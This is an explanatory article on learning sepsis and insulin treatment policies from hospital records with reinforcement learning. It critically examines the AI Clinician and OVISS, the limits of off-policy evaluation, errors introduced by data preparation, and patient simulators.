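Whether it would also deal with confounding depends on how patients are assigned to the new treatment. In a randomized trial, severity no longer influences treatment. In the drug example, a coin toss would put about 250 severe patients in each group, and mortality would be about 30% in both. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance and, unlike hidden confounding, shrinks as more patients enter the study.

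Even then, the algorithm would still lack the missing measurement. If nobody recorded which patients were severely ill, a trial can show that a drug has no benefit on average, but not whether it helps those patients. In the simulated control tasks of *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, a standard algorithm that lacked part of the relevant information performed less than half as well as one that had all of it.

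Decision support provides less evidence about a treatment rule than randomization does. Clinicians who can decline a recommendation will tend to do so for patients who look worse than their charts suggest. A comparison of patients whose clinicians accepted the advice with patients whose clinicians rejected it is then confounded in the same way as the original records, and adding more patients does not remove the confounding.

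## Policies learned from hospital records

Two sepsis studies illustrate the treatment policies researchers have learned from hospital records so far. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, chooses doses of fluid and vasopressors for up to three days. The rule from the 2025 OVISS study determines only when to add vasopressin for a patient already on norepinephrine. Both research groups reported that patients died less often when their care had matched the policy, and wanted prospective tests before clinicians used it at the bedside.

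### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, used two American databases to develop a policy on 17,083 admissions to one teaching hospital and test it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Each admission contributed up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour blocks. An algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 states according to 48 variables. For each state, the policy specified one of 25 pairs of fluid and vasopressor doses, chosen to maximize the chance of survival at 90 days, with values again running from −100 to +100.

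The states depend on how the clustering happens to start, so the researchers built 500 versions of the policy. They scored each version by weighted importance sampling on patients they had held back, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. Picking the best of 500 favours versions that scored well by chance, so the test in the second database was essential. There the estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, and in the abstract the researchers call the policy's value "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

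Taken literally, that is a very large effect. In the second database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. Without discounting, a policy's value is 100 × (1 − 2 × mortality), so a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, and discounting would lower that further. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that even a small percentage reduction in sepsis deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year, but they did not predict that hospitals would halve those deaths. An estimate this large is itself a reason to suspect the evaluation.

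On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. When clinicians' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in 75% of cases. Among patients who received less than recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min.

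The researchers also ran a concordance analysis. Mortality was lowest where the actual and recommended doses agreed, and it rose as the gap widened in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues found the same shape for randomly chosen doses, as described above, and the AI Clinician's own figures suggest why. Clinicians' vasopressor dose was very close to the recommended dose 58% of the time. But patients received no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the policy would have given none 70% of the time, so the two must have agreed on giving none at least 53% of the time. They could therefore have agreed on an actual dose at most 5% of the time. Most of the patients whose care matched the policy received no vasopressor and would have received none under the policy, and such patients tend to survive.

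Komorowski and colleagues listed several limitations, including that the policy sometimes had laboratory values before clinicians could have seen them. They imagined software that suggests treatment in real time, and wrote that it would first need prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

### Objections to the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) critiqued the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* To see how its policy would treat individual patients, they trained a similar model on 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

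The most serious objection was that a policy of giving no drugs also outscored the clinicians in most runs. The reply's explanation is the one described earlier, that only patients who did not need the drugs match such a policy. According to the reply, the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician prescribes more vasopressor than clinicians do. This answers the objection only in part. It shows that the AI Clinician's policy differs from giving no drugs, but the explanation also means that the estimator can rank a policy above clinicians because of which patients happen to match it. The patients who match the AI Clinician are a selected group too, and nobody has shown that they are a fair sample.

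The reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, and the authors took this as evidence that the policy avoids rare decisions. But 5% is a low threshold, since two consecutive choices at that rate give a patient a weight of 400. In the other 237 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action at most 5% of the time.

Jeter and colleagues also presented one patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed near 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while clinicians barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that one chosen case proves little and that the doses shown beside it came from a different model. They also suggested that "external factors" probably explained the clinicians' behaviour.

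Hospital records may not mark a decision to stop aggressive treatment and keep the patient comfortable. The record then shows low blood pressure, little vasopressor and a death, and an algorithm may infer that a higher dose would have saved the patient. This error would bias a learned policy toward higher doses, and the AI Clinician differs from clinicians mainly by recommending more vasopressor. Studies of this cohort exclude palliative patients, according to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026), but researchers can exclude only the patients they can identify.

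The reply is stronger on the choice of reward. Jeter and colleagues had stressed avoiding low blood pressure and proposed systems that respond quickly when it falls. Komorowski and colleagues pointed to trials in which treatment improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation but did not improve survival, and sometimes worsened it. They therefore kept survival as the goal, though they conceded that four-hour blocks were coarse.

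They also defended the model's fit by simulating 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy, which gave a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. The match is close, but it tests the model only on the care that clinicians gave. The earlier analysis that wrongly attributed deaths to a useless drug would pass the same test, because it reproduces the overall mortality of 30% exactly.

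By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less about how the AI Clinician should be used than about the statistics. The reply describes it as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device", meant to narrow the wide range of treatments clinicians now give.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, a narrower question that no randomized trial has settled. They used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals who had septic shock and were already on norepinephrine. They derived a rule for when to start vasopressin from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, set aside another 628 from the same hospitals, and tested the rule on 10,217 patients in three other datasets.

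The researchers divided each stay into one-hour blocks, for up to 120 hours after the onset of shock. In each block the rule either starts vasopressin or waits, based on the patient's baseline characteristics and 14 measurements that change over time. The reward combines death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose, each multiplied by a coefficient the researchers chose. The table compares the rule with observed practice in the three external datasets.

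| Dataset | Patients | Started on vasopressin (clinicians / rule) | Median norepinephrine dose at start, µg/kg/min (clinicians / rule) | Median hours after onset (clinicians / rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, one Boston hospital | 3,056 | 1,485 / 2,649 | 0.28 / 0.16 | 4 / 5 |
| eICU-CRD, 208 US hospitals | 910 | 179 / 813 | 0.68 / 0.35 | 6 / 3 |
| UPMC, 18 Pennsylvania hospitals | 6,251 | 1,522 / 5,422 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 6 / 4 |
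| All three | 10,217 | 3,186 (31%) / 8,884 (87%) | 0.37 / 0.20 | 5 / 4 |

The median norepinephrine doses of 0.37 and 0.20 describe different groups, because the rule would treat almost three times as many patients as clinicians did. The difference between them therefore doesn't show how much earlier the rule would start vasopressin in a given patient. Only 2,362 patients both received vasopressin and had a recommendation for it, so roughly 6,500 of the patients whom the rule would treat never got the drug. OVISS set out to study timing, but the rule differs from clinicians most on who should receive vasopressin at all. The rule also doesn't use 0.20 as a threshold. The middle half of its recommendations fell at norepinephrine doses between 0.08 and 0.45, and in Boston it typically started vasopressin an hour later than clinicians did.

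The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% CI, 15 to 52). These points measure a composite reward and can't be converted into lives saved. The composite also favours vasopressin for a reason unrelated to survival. Earlier trials showed that vasopressin lets clinicians reduce norepinephrine, and a lower norepinephrine dose raises the reward directly and can raise it further through the SOFA score, which counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. Still, the advantage also appeared when the researchers looked at mortality alone, at 29 points (27 to 34). In the 628 California patients, the estimated advantage was 15 points (−48 to 129), which was too imprecise to interpret.

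These estimates are based on far fewer than 10,217 patients. Clinicians started vasopressin in the hour the rule recommended for 338 patients. By subtraction, about 500 more never received vasopressin and the rule never recommended it for them. If the researchers evaluated the rule as a fixed yes-or-no choice, only these two groups, about 8% of patients, matched it throughout. The effective sample size would be even smaller because the weights are unequal.

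### What the odds ratio of 0.81 measures

The best-known OVISS result comes from a concordance analysis more careful than the AI Clinician's. For every hour of every stay, the researchers recorded whether the clinicians' action matched the rule. They compared the odds of death after matching and non-matching hours, weighting the data to adjust for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death were about a fifth lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81; 95% CI, 0.73 to 0.91).

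This ratio compares hours when care matched the rule with hours when it didn't, and what counts as a match changes during a stay. Before the rule recommends vasopressin, care matches if clinicians withhold the drug, as they usually do for less ill patients. Afterward, care matches only if they start it, as they usually do for sicker patients. The ratio combines both periods, and if the recorded data capture severity imperfectly, it could be biased in either direction. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of vasopressin or of giving clinicians the rule.

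The quality of care could also explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring and more vigilant clinicians. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which used a similar analysis, likewise notes that patients whose care matched the learned policy may simply have been better managed.

The OVISS researchers also calculated an E-value, which follows from a standard formula. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of risks, which gives 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted. Then

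E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it changed both the chance of matching care and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. A factor of only 1.27 could raise the upper confidence limit from 0.91 to 1, making the result statistically insignificant. OVISS had no data on the source of the infection or on how soon clinicians drained or removed it. A team that does this promptly may well start vasopressin promptly too, so a hidden factor of this strength is plausible.

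Two further checks tested for associations that should not exist. The first found no association between care that matched the learned rule and death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). But this check was unlikely to detect the effect of an unrecorded illness, which would make death more likely in odd and even hours alike. The second replaced the learned rule with a fixed one, starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after onset, and also found no association with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30).

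The result was more sensitive to the researchers' own choices:

| Version of the analysis | Odds ratio for death when care matched |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, UPMC patients | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks | Not statistically significant |
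| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not statistically significant |

These results do not contradict the main analysis, since most of the intervals overlap. But they change depending on whether the analyst uses one-hour or two-hour blocks, a choice that has no effect on patients' biology. Changing the reward weights also produces a different rule, so the rule that the study's title calls "optimal" is optimal only for one set of weights.

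The researchers conclude that the rule "was associated with reduced mortality" and ask for randomized trials before bedside use. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, calls the mortality benefit "above expectations, warranting caution" and compares it with pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs, where the relative risk of death was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). It also notes that a subgroup of an earlier trial and several observational studies make it plausible that timing has an effect.

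*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a clinical review, is less guarded. It reports that OVISS "indicated that optimal strategies favored" starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose near 0.20 µg/kg/min, and compares this with the usual range of 0.25 to 0.50. The review says the best timing is uncertain, but its wording presents the median dose from a learned rule as close to a recommended threshold, which OVISS never tested.

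### Audits of balance, reward and transfer

Researchers have begun to audit policies of this kind, and the audits look at different weak points. Spear and colleagues borrowed a check from medical statistics called covariate balance. In a randomized trial, treated and untreated patients resemble each other at the start. Reweighted hospital records should show the same resemblance. For a yes-or-no treatment A, recorded measurements S and an estimated probability of treatment ê(S), the condition is

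E[ 1(A = 1) S / ê(S) − 1(A = 0) S / (1 − ê(S)) ] = 0

If the groups still differ after weighting, the model of clinicians' choices may be wrong or may omit an important factor. The groups must be similar after weighting to support a causal interpretation, but their similarity does not guarantee that the interpretation is correct.

Spear and colleagues applied it to sepsis data prepared the same way as the AI Clinician's, with 25 actions and up to 18 four-hour blocks. The groups never met the usual standard for balance, a standardized difference below 0.25. In held-out patients, weighting improved balance only in the first two blocks, or eight hours, and worsened it after that. This is largely because three successive decisions allow 25³ = 15,625 different treatment sequences, nearly as many as the admissions in the AI Clinician's development data. When the team considered only fluids, which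 leaves five actions, the improvement lasted for four blocks.

Spear and colleagues show that two common remedies for unstable weights, capping the large ones and dividing by their sum, only appear to restore balance later in the stay. With long sequences, both methods make the weights nearly equal, so the check effectively compares unweighted patients. The AI Clinician and OVISS both relied on weighted importance sampling, which also divides the weights by their sum.

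It is unclear from the study whether hidden confounding, a poor model of clinicians' choices or imprecision caused the failure. Any of the three undermines an estimate for a 72-hour policy. A rule that covers only when to start a drug is easier to check, because a patient can have at most 121 treatment histories over 120 hours, one for each possible starting hour and one for never starting. This is an advantage of the OVISS design, but it does not address factors missing from the data.

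The stroke study by Rhee, described above, tested the reward by subtracting each patient's predicted outcome from it. With disability after one year as the outcome, the apparent gain also vanished, falling from 0.0133 to −0.0004. In theory, the subtraction should leave the gap between policies unchanged, because every policy treats the same patients and so should lose the same amount of value. A shrinking gap suggests that the evaluation had failed to separate the effects of severity from those of treatment. However, the adjusted reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which may explain part of the change.

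Rhee turned these steps into a six-part checklist and applied it to three well-known papers, including the AI Clinician paper. None reported fitted Q-evaluation, the first item, and none adjusted its reward for baseline prognosis. The checklist comes from a single registry and nobody has validated it elsewhere, so failing it does not show that a policy is bad.

The audit was more useful for separating a promising hypothesis from a spurious one. Before the adjustment, hospitals whose clinicians disagreed more with the policy seemed to have more to gain from it, and the correlation between agreement and estimated benefit was −0.495. After the adjustment, it was −0.026. The pattern Rhee kept as a hypothesis came from a separate method, which estimated that the effect of treatment was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones.

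The remaining audits concern transfer to other patients. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to use the AI Clinician in the emergency department, where clinicians make many of the early decisions about sepsis. The measurements it needs were often missing. To place a patient with missing measurements in one of the 750 states, software has to fill the gaps with assumed values, so the recommendation depends partly on those assumptions. The team included Komorowski and four of the OVISS investigators, who had good reason to want the method to work.

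*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tested two sepsis models, without retraining them, on MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset that OVISS also used. In one audit, a model called MedDT had a sensitivity score of 0.10 and the paper's preferred model, HCT-RL, scored 0.01, where lower is better. The paper attributes MedDT's result to its reliance on correlations with clinicians' past actions, which becomes more hazardous as patients differ more from those in the training data. The tenfold ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because MedDT reached 91.9% on the paper's relative robustness score, compared with 100% for HCT-RL. An audit like this can expose a model that copies habits instead of responding to the patient's condition, but a model that passes may still recommend the wrong dose.

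### From a learned rule to a trial

Researchers who learn policies from records now commonly describe them as hypotheses, though they sometimes use the word loosely. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, calls its policy "hypothesis generating decision support rather than a causal treatment rule". *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes most outputs as hypothesis-generating and concludes that clinicians should stay in the loop when using them. Neither paper separates hypotheses from decision support, although the next step for a hypothesis is to test it in a study.

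Prospective trials of learned treatment policies are rare. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on past data, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

OVISS shows that hospital records can supply several parts of a trial's design. The rule learned from them is precise enough to write into a protocol, since it gives a yes or no for any hour of any patient's stay. The records also show that the rule would change the care of most patients, so the two arms of a trial would differ substantially. Mortality was 41% across the external datasets, which provides an expected rate for the trial.

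They are a poor guide to the size of the benefit, which affects how large a trial must be. If the true odds ratio for death were 0.81, mortality would fall from 41% to about 36%, and a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each arm. If the effect were the 5% relative reduction suggested by the pooled trials, mortality would fall to 39%, and the trial would need more than 9,000 in each arm. Investigators who relied on the concordance result could run a trial far too small to detect the smaller effect and wrongly conclude that timing doesn't matter.

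They would also have to decide whether to test the learned rule itself or a simpler version. OVISS offers little support for simplifying. Three simple rules had significantly higher odds of death than observed practice, but all three wait for signs of advanced shock, such as a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 µg/kg/min, so they don't test starting early. The fixed rule of starting everyone after two hours was no better than usual care. On this evidence, any advantage would have to come from choosing the right moment for each patient. The learned rule bases that timing mainly on time since onset, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. A threshold is much easier for hospitals to adopt, however, and the VASSPR trial compares two, starting vasopressin at a vasopressor dose equivalent to 0.1 or to 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, according to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*. The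 result will provide evidence on whether earlier vasopressin helps, but even a clear benefit would not show whether the OVISS rule improves on a simple threshold.

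## Tests on simulated patients

A simulator computes a virtual patient's next condition from the current condition and the treatment. Researchers can restart the same patient, change one dose and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with hospital records. They can also let a learned policy treat thousands of virtual patients and measure the outcomes. This gives the policy's true value within the simulator, which they can compare with the value they would have estimated from records.

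*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests how well off-policy evaluation ranks treatment policies for simulated sepsis patients. The simulator has eight actions, one for each combination of giving or withholding antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Each treatment raises or lowers certain vital signs with fixed probabilities. The researchers generated simulated patient records and trained many candidate policies on part of them. They ranked the candidates by off-policy evaluation on the rest, then checked the ranking against the candidates' true values, which is impossible with hospital records.

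Simulation can also expose mistakes in how researchers prepare the data. The formulas for off-policy evaluation assume that the measurements describing a patient were taken before the treatment they are supposed to explain, which was not the case in much of the sepsis research.

### Treatments paired with later measurements

Most learned sepsis policies use four-hour blocks, as the AI Clinician does, with one summary of the patient and one action per block. Suppose the patient in septic shock from the first section has this morning:

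| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 58 | Low dose |
| 9:00 | 55 | Clinician doubles the dose |
| 10:00 | 67 | Unchanged |
| 11:00 | 72 | Unchanged |

The average pressure for the block is 63, which cannot be calculated until noon. The clinician doubled the norepinephrine three hours earlier, when the pressure was 55. If researchers pair the average with the dose from the same block, the clinician appears to have doubled the dose at a pressure of 63, which the extra norepinephrine had helped to produce. At the bedside, the policy would receive the average at noon and have to choose a dose for the afternoon, but it was trained on averages paired with doses that clinicians had already given.

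This error, called temporal misalignment, can hide a treatment's entire benefit. Suppose 1,000 patients have low blood pressure at 8:00 and clinicians toss a coin to decide which of them to treat immediately.

| Pressure at noon | Treated at 8:00 | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 350, of whom 35 die (10%) | 150, of whom 15 die (10%) |
| Still low | 150, of whom 60 die (40%) | 350, of whom 140 die (40%) |
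| All patients | 500, of whom 95 die (19%) | 500, of whom 155 die (31%) |

The bottom row correctly shows that treatment saves 12 patients in every 100. An algorithm that uses the noon pressure as the patient's state compares patients within each of the upper rows, where mortality is the same with and without the drug, so it estimates that the drug has no effect. If the reward includes even a small penalty for using the drug, the algorithm will recommend withholding it.

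Off-policy evaluation on the same data makes the same mistake. With the noon pressure as the state, importance sampling estimates a mortality of 25% both for treating everyone and for treating nobody. The true figures are 19% and 31%. The coin toss rules out confounding, and a larger sample would not change the result.

In *Off by a beat*, Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo (2026) report that this problem affects about 80% of published sepsis studies, and that misalignment led to wrong recommendations in nearly half of patient states. Nobody treated patients according to the recommendations, so these are not clinical results. If most studies prepare their data in the same faulty way, as the 80% figure suggests, several of them can reach the same wrong recommendation, and their agreement is poor evidence that it is right.

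### The one-step correction and its cost

Shifting the treatments by one step corrects this. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* uses the corrected pairing, in which the state sₖ summarizes the measurements up to the end of one block and the action aₖ is the treatment in the next. In the example, the summary of 8:00 to noon is paired with the doses from noon to 16:00. The policy then learns from the information that would be available at the bedside.

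But the shift also loses information. Suppose the patient's pressure falls to 54 at 13:00 and her clinician raises the dose at 13:15. The corrected data pair that decision with the morning's average of 63. The fall that prompted the decision goes into the afternoon's summary, where it looks like a result of the higher dose.

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris measured how often this happens. They used the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, because clinicians adjust insulin in response to a single measurement, blood glucose. In 39,342 cases a high reading preceded an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049 a low reading preceded a reduction, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Dividing the records into blocks of time reversed the apparent order in more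 than 70% of these pairs, and longer blocks reversed more of them.

Shorter blocks help so little because a response 14 minutes after a high reading usually still falls in the same block. If the reading comes at a random moment, the chance of this is 1 − 14/240, or 94%, for four-hour blocks and 77% for one-hour blocks. The chance drops below half only when blocks are shorter than 28 minutes.

The corrected pairing is still better, because a policy cannot use measurements from the future. But the state now omits whatever prompted the clinician to act, so the data preparation creates hidden confounding even when the hospital recorded the measurement perfectly.

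### A simulated trial of insulin policies

The same team used a simulator to measure the damage done by resampling, which converts irregular records into evenly spaced ones. Of the 50 healthcare studies in the team's review, 43 had resampled their data, and only one of the other seven explicitly modelled the irregular gaps between decisions.

The UVA/Padova simulator models glucose and insulin in people with type 1 diabetes. The team used 30 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children, and kept six for the final test. Blood glucose changed every ten minutes, but each chosen insulin rate stayed in force for a random period between ten minutes and two hours. The reward depended on keeping glucose in a healthy range, with a heavy penalty for extreme values.

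A program trained to about 70–80% of its best performance acted as the clinician and generated ten million steps of data. The team prepared four versions of these data: one kept the original timings, one treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, and two averaged everything over blocks of two or four hours. On each version they trained three algorithms: one that only imitates the simulated clinician, conservative Q-learning, and implicit Q-learning, which also keeps a policy close to the treatments in the data. They repeated each training run 50 times and then tested the policies on new virtual patients.

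| Training data | Live results of the two Q-learning methods | Value predicted by fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original timings | Clearly better than the simulated clinician | Close to the true value |
| Ten-minute steps | No better than the clinician, apart from a modest gain for implicit Q-learning | Close to the true value |
| Two-hour blocks | No better than the clinician | Much too high |
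| Four-hour blocks | Worse than the clinician | Much too high |

Resampling reduced performance by up to 60% compared with the original timings. Retrospective evaluation did not reveal this loss. For policies trained on two-hour and four-hour blocks, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The evaluation model had learned from the same averaged data as the policies, so it shared their errors, as in the example of the noon blood pressures. A research group with only hospital records would have seen a promising policy and might have started a trial.

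Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, an earlier account of the simulations, propose three mechanisms:

1. Averaging produces patient histories that never happened. A dangerous low and a dangerous high can average to a normal reading, and several dose changes can merge into one that no clinician made.
2. The policy learns the wrong expectation about when it will next be able to act. If it trained on ten-minute steps, it may choose a dose that is safe for ten minutes and then have to leave it running for two hours.
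3. Errors accumulate when there are more decisions. A single two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate choices, and each is a chance to push the patient into a condition that the data do not cover.

The third mechanism would explain why policies trained on ten-minute steps performed worse than expected even when they could act every ten minutes. The experiments do not show how much of the loss each mechanism caused.

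The team recommends keeping the real intervals between decisions. In the usual training method, an action's estimated value moves towards r + γV(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The recommended version replaces γ with γ^Δt, where Δt is the time until the next decision, and r includes all the rewards collected in between. If γ is 0.99 for each ten-minute step, a state two hours away counts for 0.99¹², or about 89%, of its value. The algorithm can then distinguish a dose that ran for ten minutes from the same dose that ran for two hours.

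The loss in sepsis could differ from the 60% seen in the simulator. Simulated decisions were never more than two hours apart, so every four-hour block merged at least two of them. Blocks should do less damage where doses change rarely. In the live tests, policies also had to decide every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours. Policies trained on four-hour blocks were never tested making decisions every four hours, which might have suited them better. The team adds that averaging may do more damage for a simulated patient with only a few measurements than for a real one with dozens. On the other hand, the simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so averaging real records also discards the information in their timing.

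### Choosing a step length for sepsis

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using real records from 18,377 intensive care stays for sepsis, in which 5.9% of patients died. On a scale where 100 meant that every patient survived, the clinicians scored 94.09.

A policy that chooses a dose every four hours is hard to compare with one that chooses every hour, because each involves a different set of decisions. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, Sun and Tang therefore repeated each of its choices four times. The table shows the results for the more stable of their two training methods, with the effective sample size in brackets.

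| Step length in training | Estimated value on one-hour data | Estimated value on four-hour data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 94.9 (163) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 94.9 (163) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 94.9 (162) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 94.4 (144) |

They conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall, but the evidence is thin. They tested each of the four policies on data at all four step lengths, and in 15 of the 16 combinations the 95% confidence interval included the clinicians' score. The highest value in the table, 97.6, has the smallest effective sample size. With the other training method, eight-hour policies scored highest on three of the four datasets, once with an effective sample size of about 2.

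The comparison is more informative about a trade-off in step length. Shorter steps make a policy more realistic because they follow the patient more closely, but they also add decisions, which reduces the effective sample size and leaves less evidence for evaluating the policy. During model selection, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour data but only about 80 with one-hour data.

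These values are also estimates from records that researchers had already divided into blocks, and this kind of evaluation failed in the insulin simulator. Because every stay had to last at least eight hours, the study left out the patients who died or recovered soonest. Some of them might have shown the greatest difference between a one-hour and an eight-hour step. Sun and Tang call step length a core design choice, and their results support that claim more firmly than they support any particular length. The main result of OVISS also depended on block length, which is another reason to take the choice seriously.

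### When a processing error reaches patients

Suppose a hospital automated the policy from the noon blood pressure example. The system would withhold a useful drug from every patient with low pressure, and 12 more of every 100 such patients would die than if all had received it. The developers' retrospective evaluation would have predicted no difference in deaths, so only monitoring could then reveal the increase.

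If researchers instead treated the recommendation as a hypothesis, they could run a trial comparing withholding the drug with giving it. If mortality is 31% without the drug and 19% with it, about 200 patients in each group would usually be enough to reveal the harm. Around 24 patients would die who would have lived with the drug, but the trial would limit the damage.

Perhaps more often, a processing error would suggest a benefit where there is none. Researchers would then recruit hundreds or thousands of patients for a trial that finds no difference, using money and years that could have gone to a better question. They can reduce this risk with little effort by repeating the analysis with corrected pairing and several step lengths before they propose a trial. If a recommendation disappears when the blocks change from four hours to two, there is little reason to test it on patients, though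 one that remains may still be wrong.

### What simulators leave out

The diabetes simulator is unusually well established. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin control, and that its results agreed with measurements in people. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions did not include how insulin sensitivity varies over the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version corrected this. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator also leaves out physical activity.

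An insulin controller that works in such a simulator may therefore fail in a person who goes for a run. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of methods for controlling blood glucose, warns that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in patients, and recommends using simulation to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. The insulin trial fits this use because it showed that a common way of preparing data can fail even when the simulated patients are simple and the algorithm has millions of examples. That is a good reason to distrust the method in harder conditions. It is less certain that the original timings, which succeeded in simulation, would also succeed in real patients.

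Researchers often build sepsis simulators from hospital records. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) offer one for comparing algorithms, but warn that it "should not be used to draw conclusions that guide medical practice".

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed patient simulator, which combines simple equations for physiology with a neural network that learns what the equations miss. It can compute a patient's condition after any interval, so a policy can choose a treatment and how long to wait before the next decision. On 70 test patients, policies trained on a broad population achieved an average SOFA score of 7.45 with flexible timing and 7.96 without it (lower is better). For policies trained on the individual patient's own simulator, flexible timing improved the average from 6.41 to 6.20 but worsened the final score from 5.63 to 5.87.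 The researchers trained each policy only once, and scores varied by about two points between patients, so these differences do not establish whether flexible timing helps.

The design of the simulator also favours some treatments over others. Its sepsis version tracks six measurements, including lactate and urine output, but not blood pressure, which vasopressors are meant to raise. Its equations make vasopressors increase lactate, and its reward penalises a vasopressor dose twice, once as a sign of organ failure and again through a separate penalty. The neural network may learn some of the drugs' benefits from the records, but a policy that uses little vasopressor still starts with a scoring advantage that does not reflect patient outcomes.

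A simulator built from records can also inherit their confounding. Suppose a simulator learned from the records in the earlier example of the useless drug. Withholding the drug would reduce simulated mortality to 18%, so an estimate of 18% from the records would appear correct when tested against the simulator, even though mortality in a hospital would stay at 30%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with recorded patients supports the simulator's predictions only for the treatments those patients received, not for other treatments a learned policy might choose. Agreement with a second set of hospital records would have the same limit. They suggest that stronger support would have to come from experiments with treatments, independent tests of the physiology, or records of more varied care combined with suitable causal assumptions.

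## How clinicians inspect a policy that disagrees with them

When a learned policy disagrees with clinicians, hospital records and simulators are not enough to establish whether the policy's treatment is better, so the question requires a trial. But a policy with 750 patient states may disagree with clinicians in hundreds of them, which is too many to test in trials. Clinicians therefore inspect the disagreements to decide which ones are worth testing.

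### Trajectory inspection

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 intensive care admissions, and looked for the cases where it was most likely to be wrong. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Select surprising cases. These are states where the policy recommends far more aggressive treatment than clinicians gave, and patients for whom the model predicts a far better outcome than they had.
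2. Simulate several courses for each patient under the policy, starting from her recorded condition, and set them beside her real course and her clinical notes.
3. Turn anything suspicious into a question and answer it with the whole data set.

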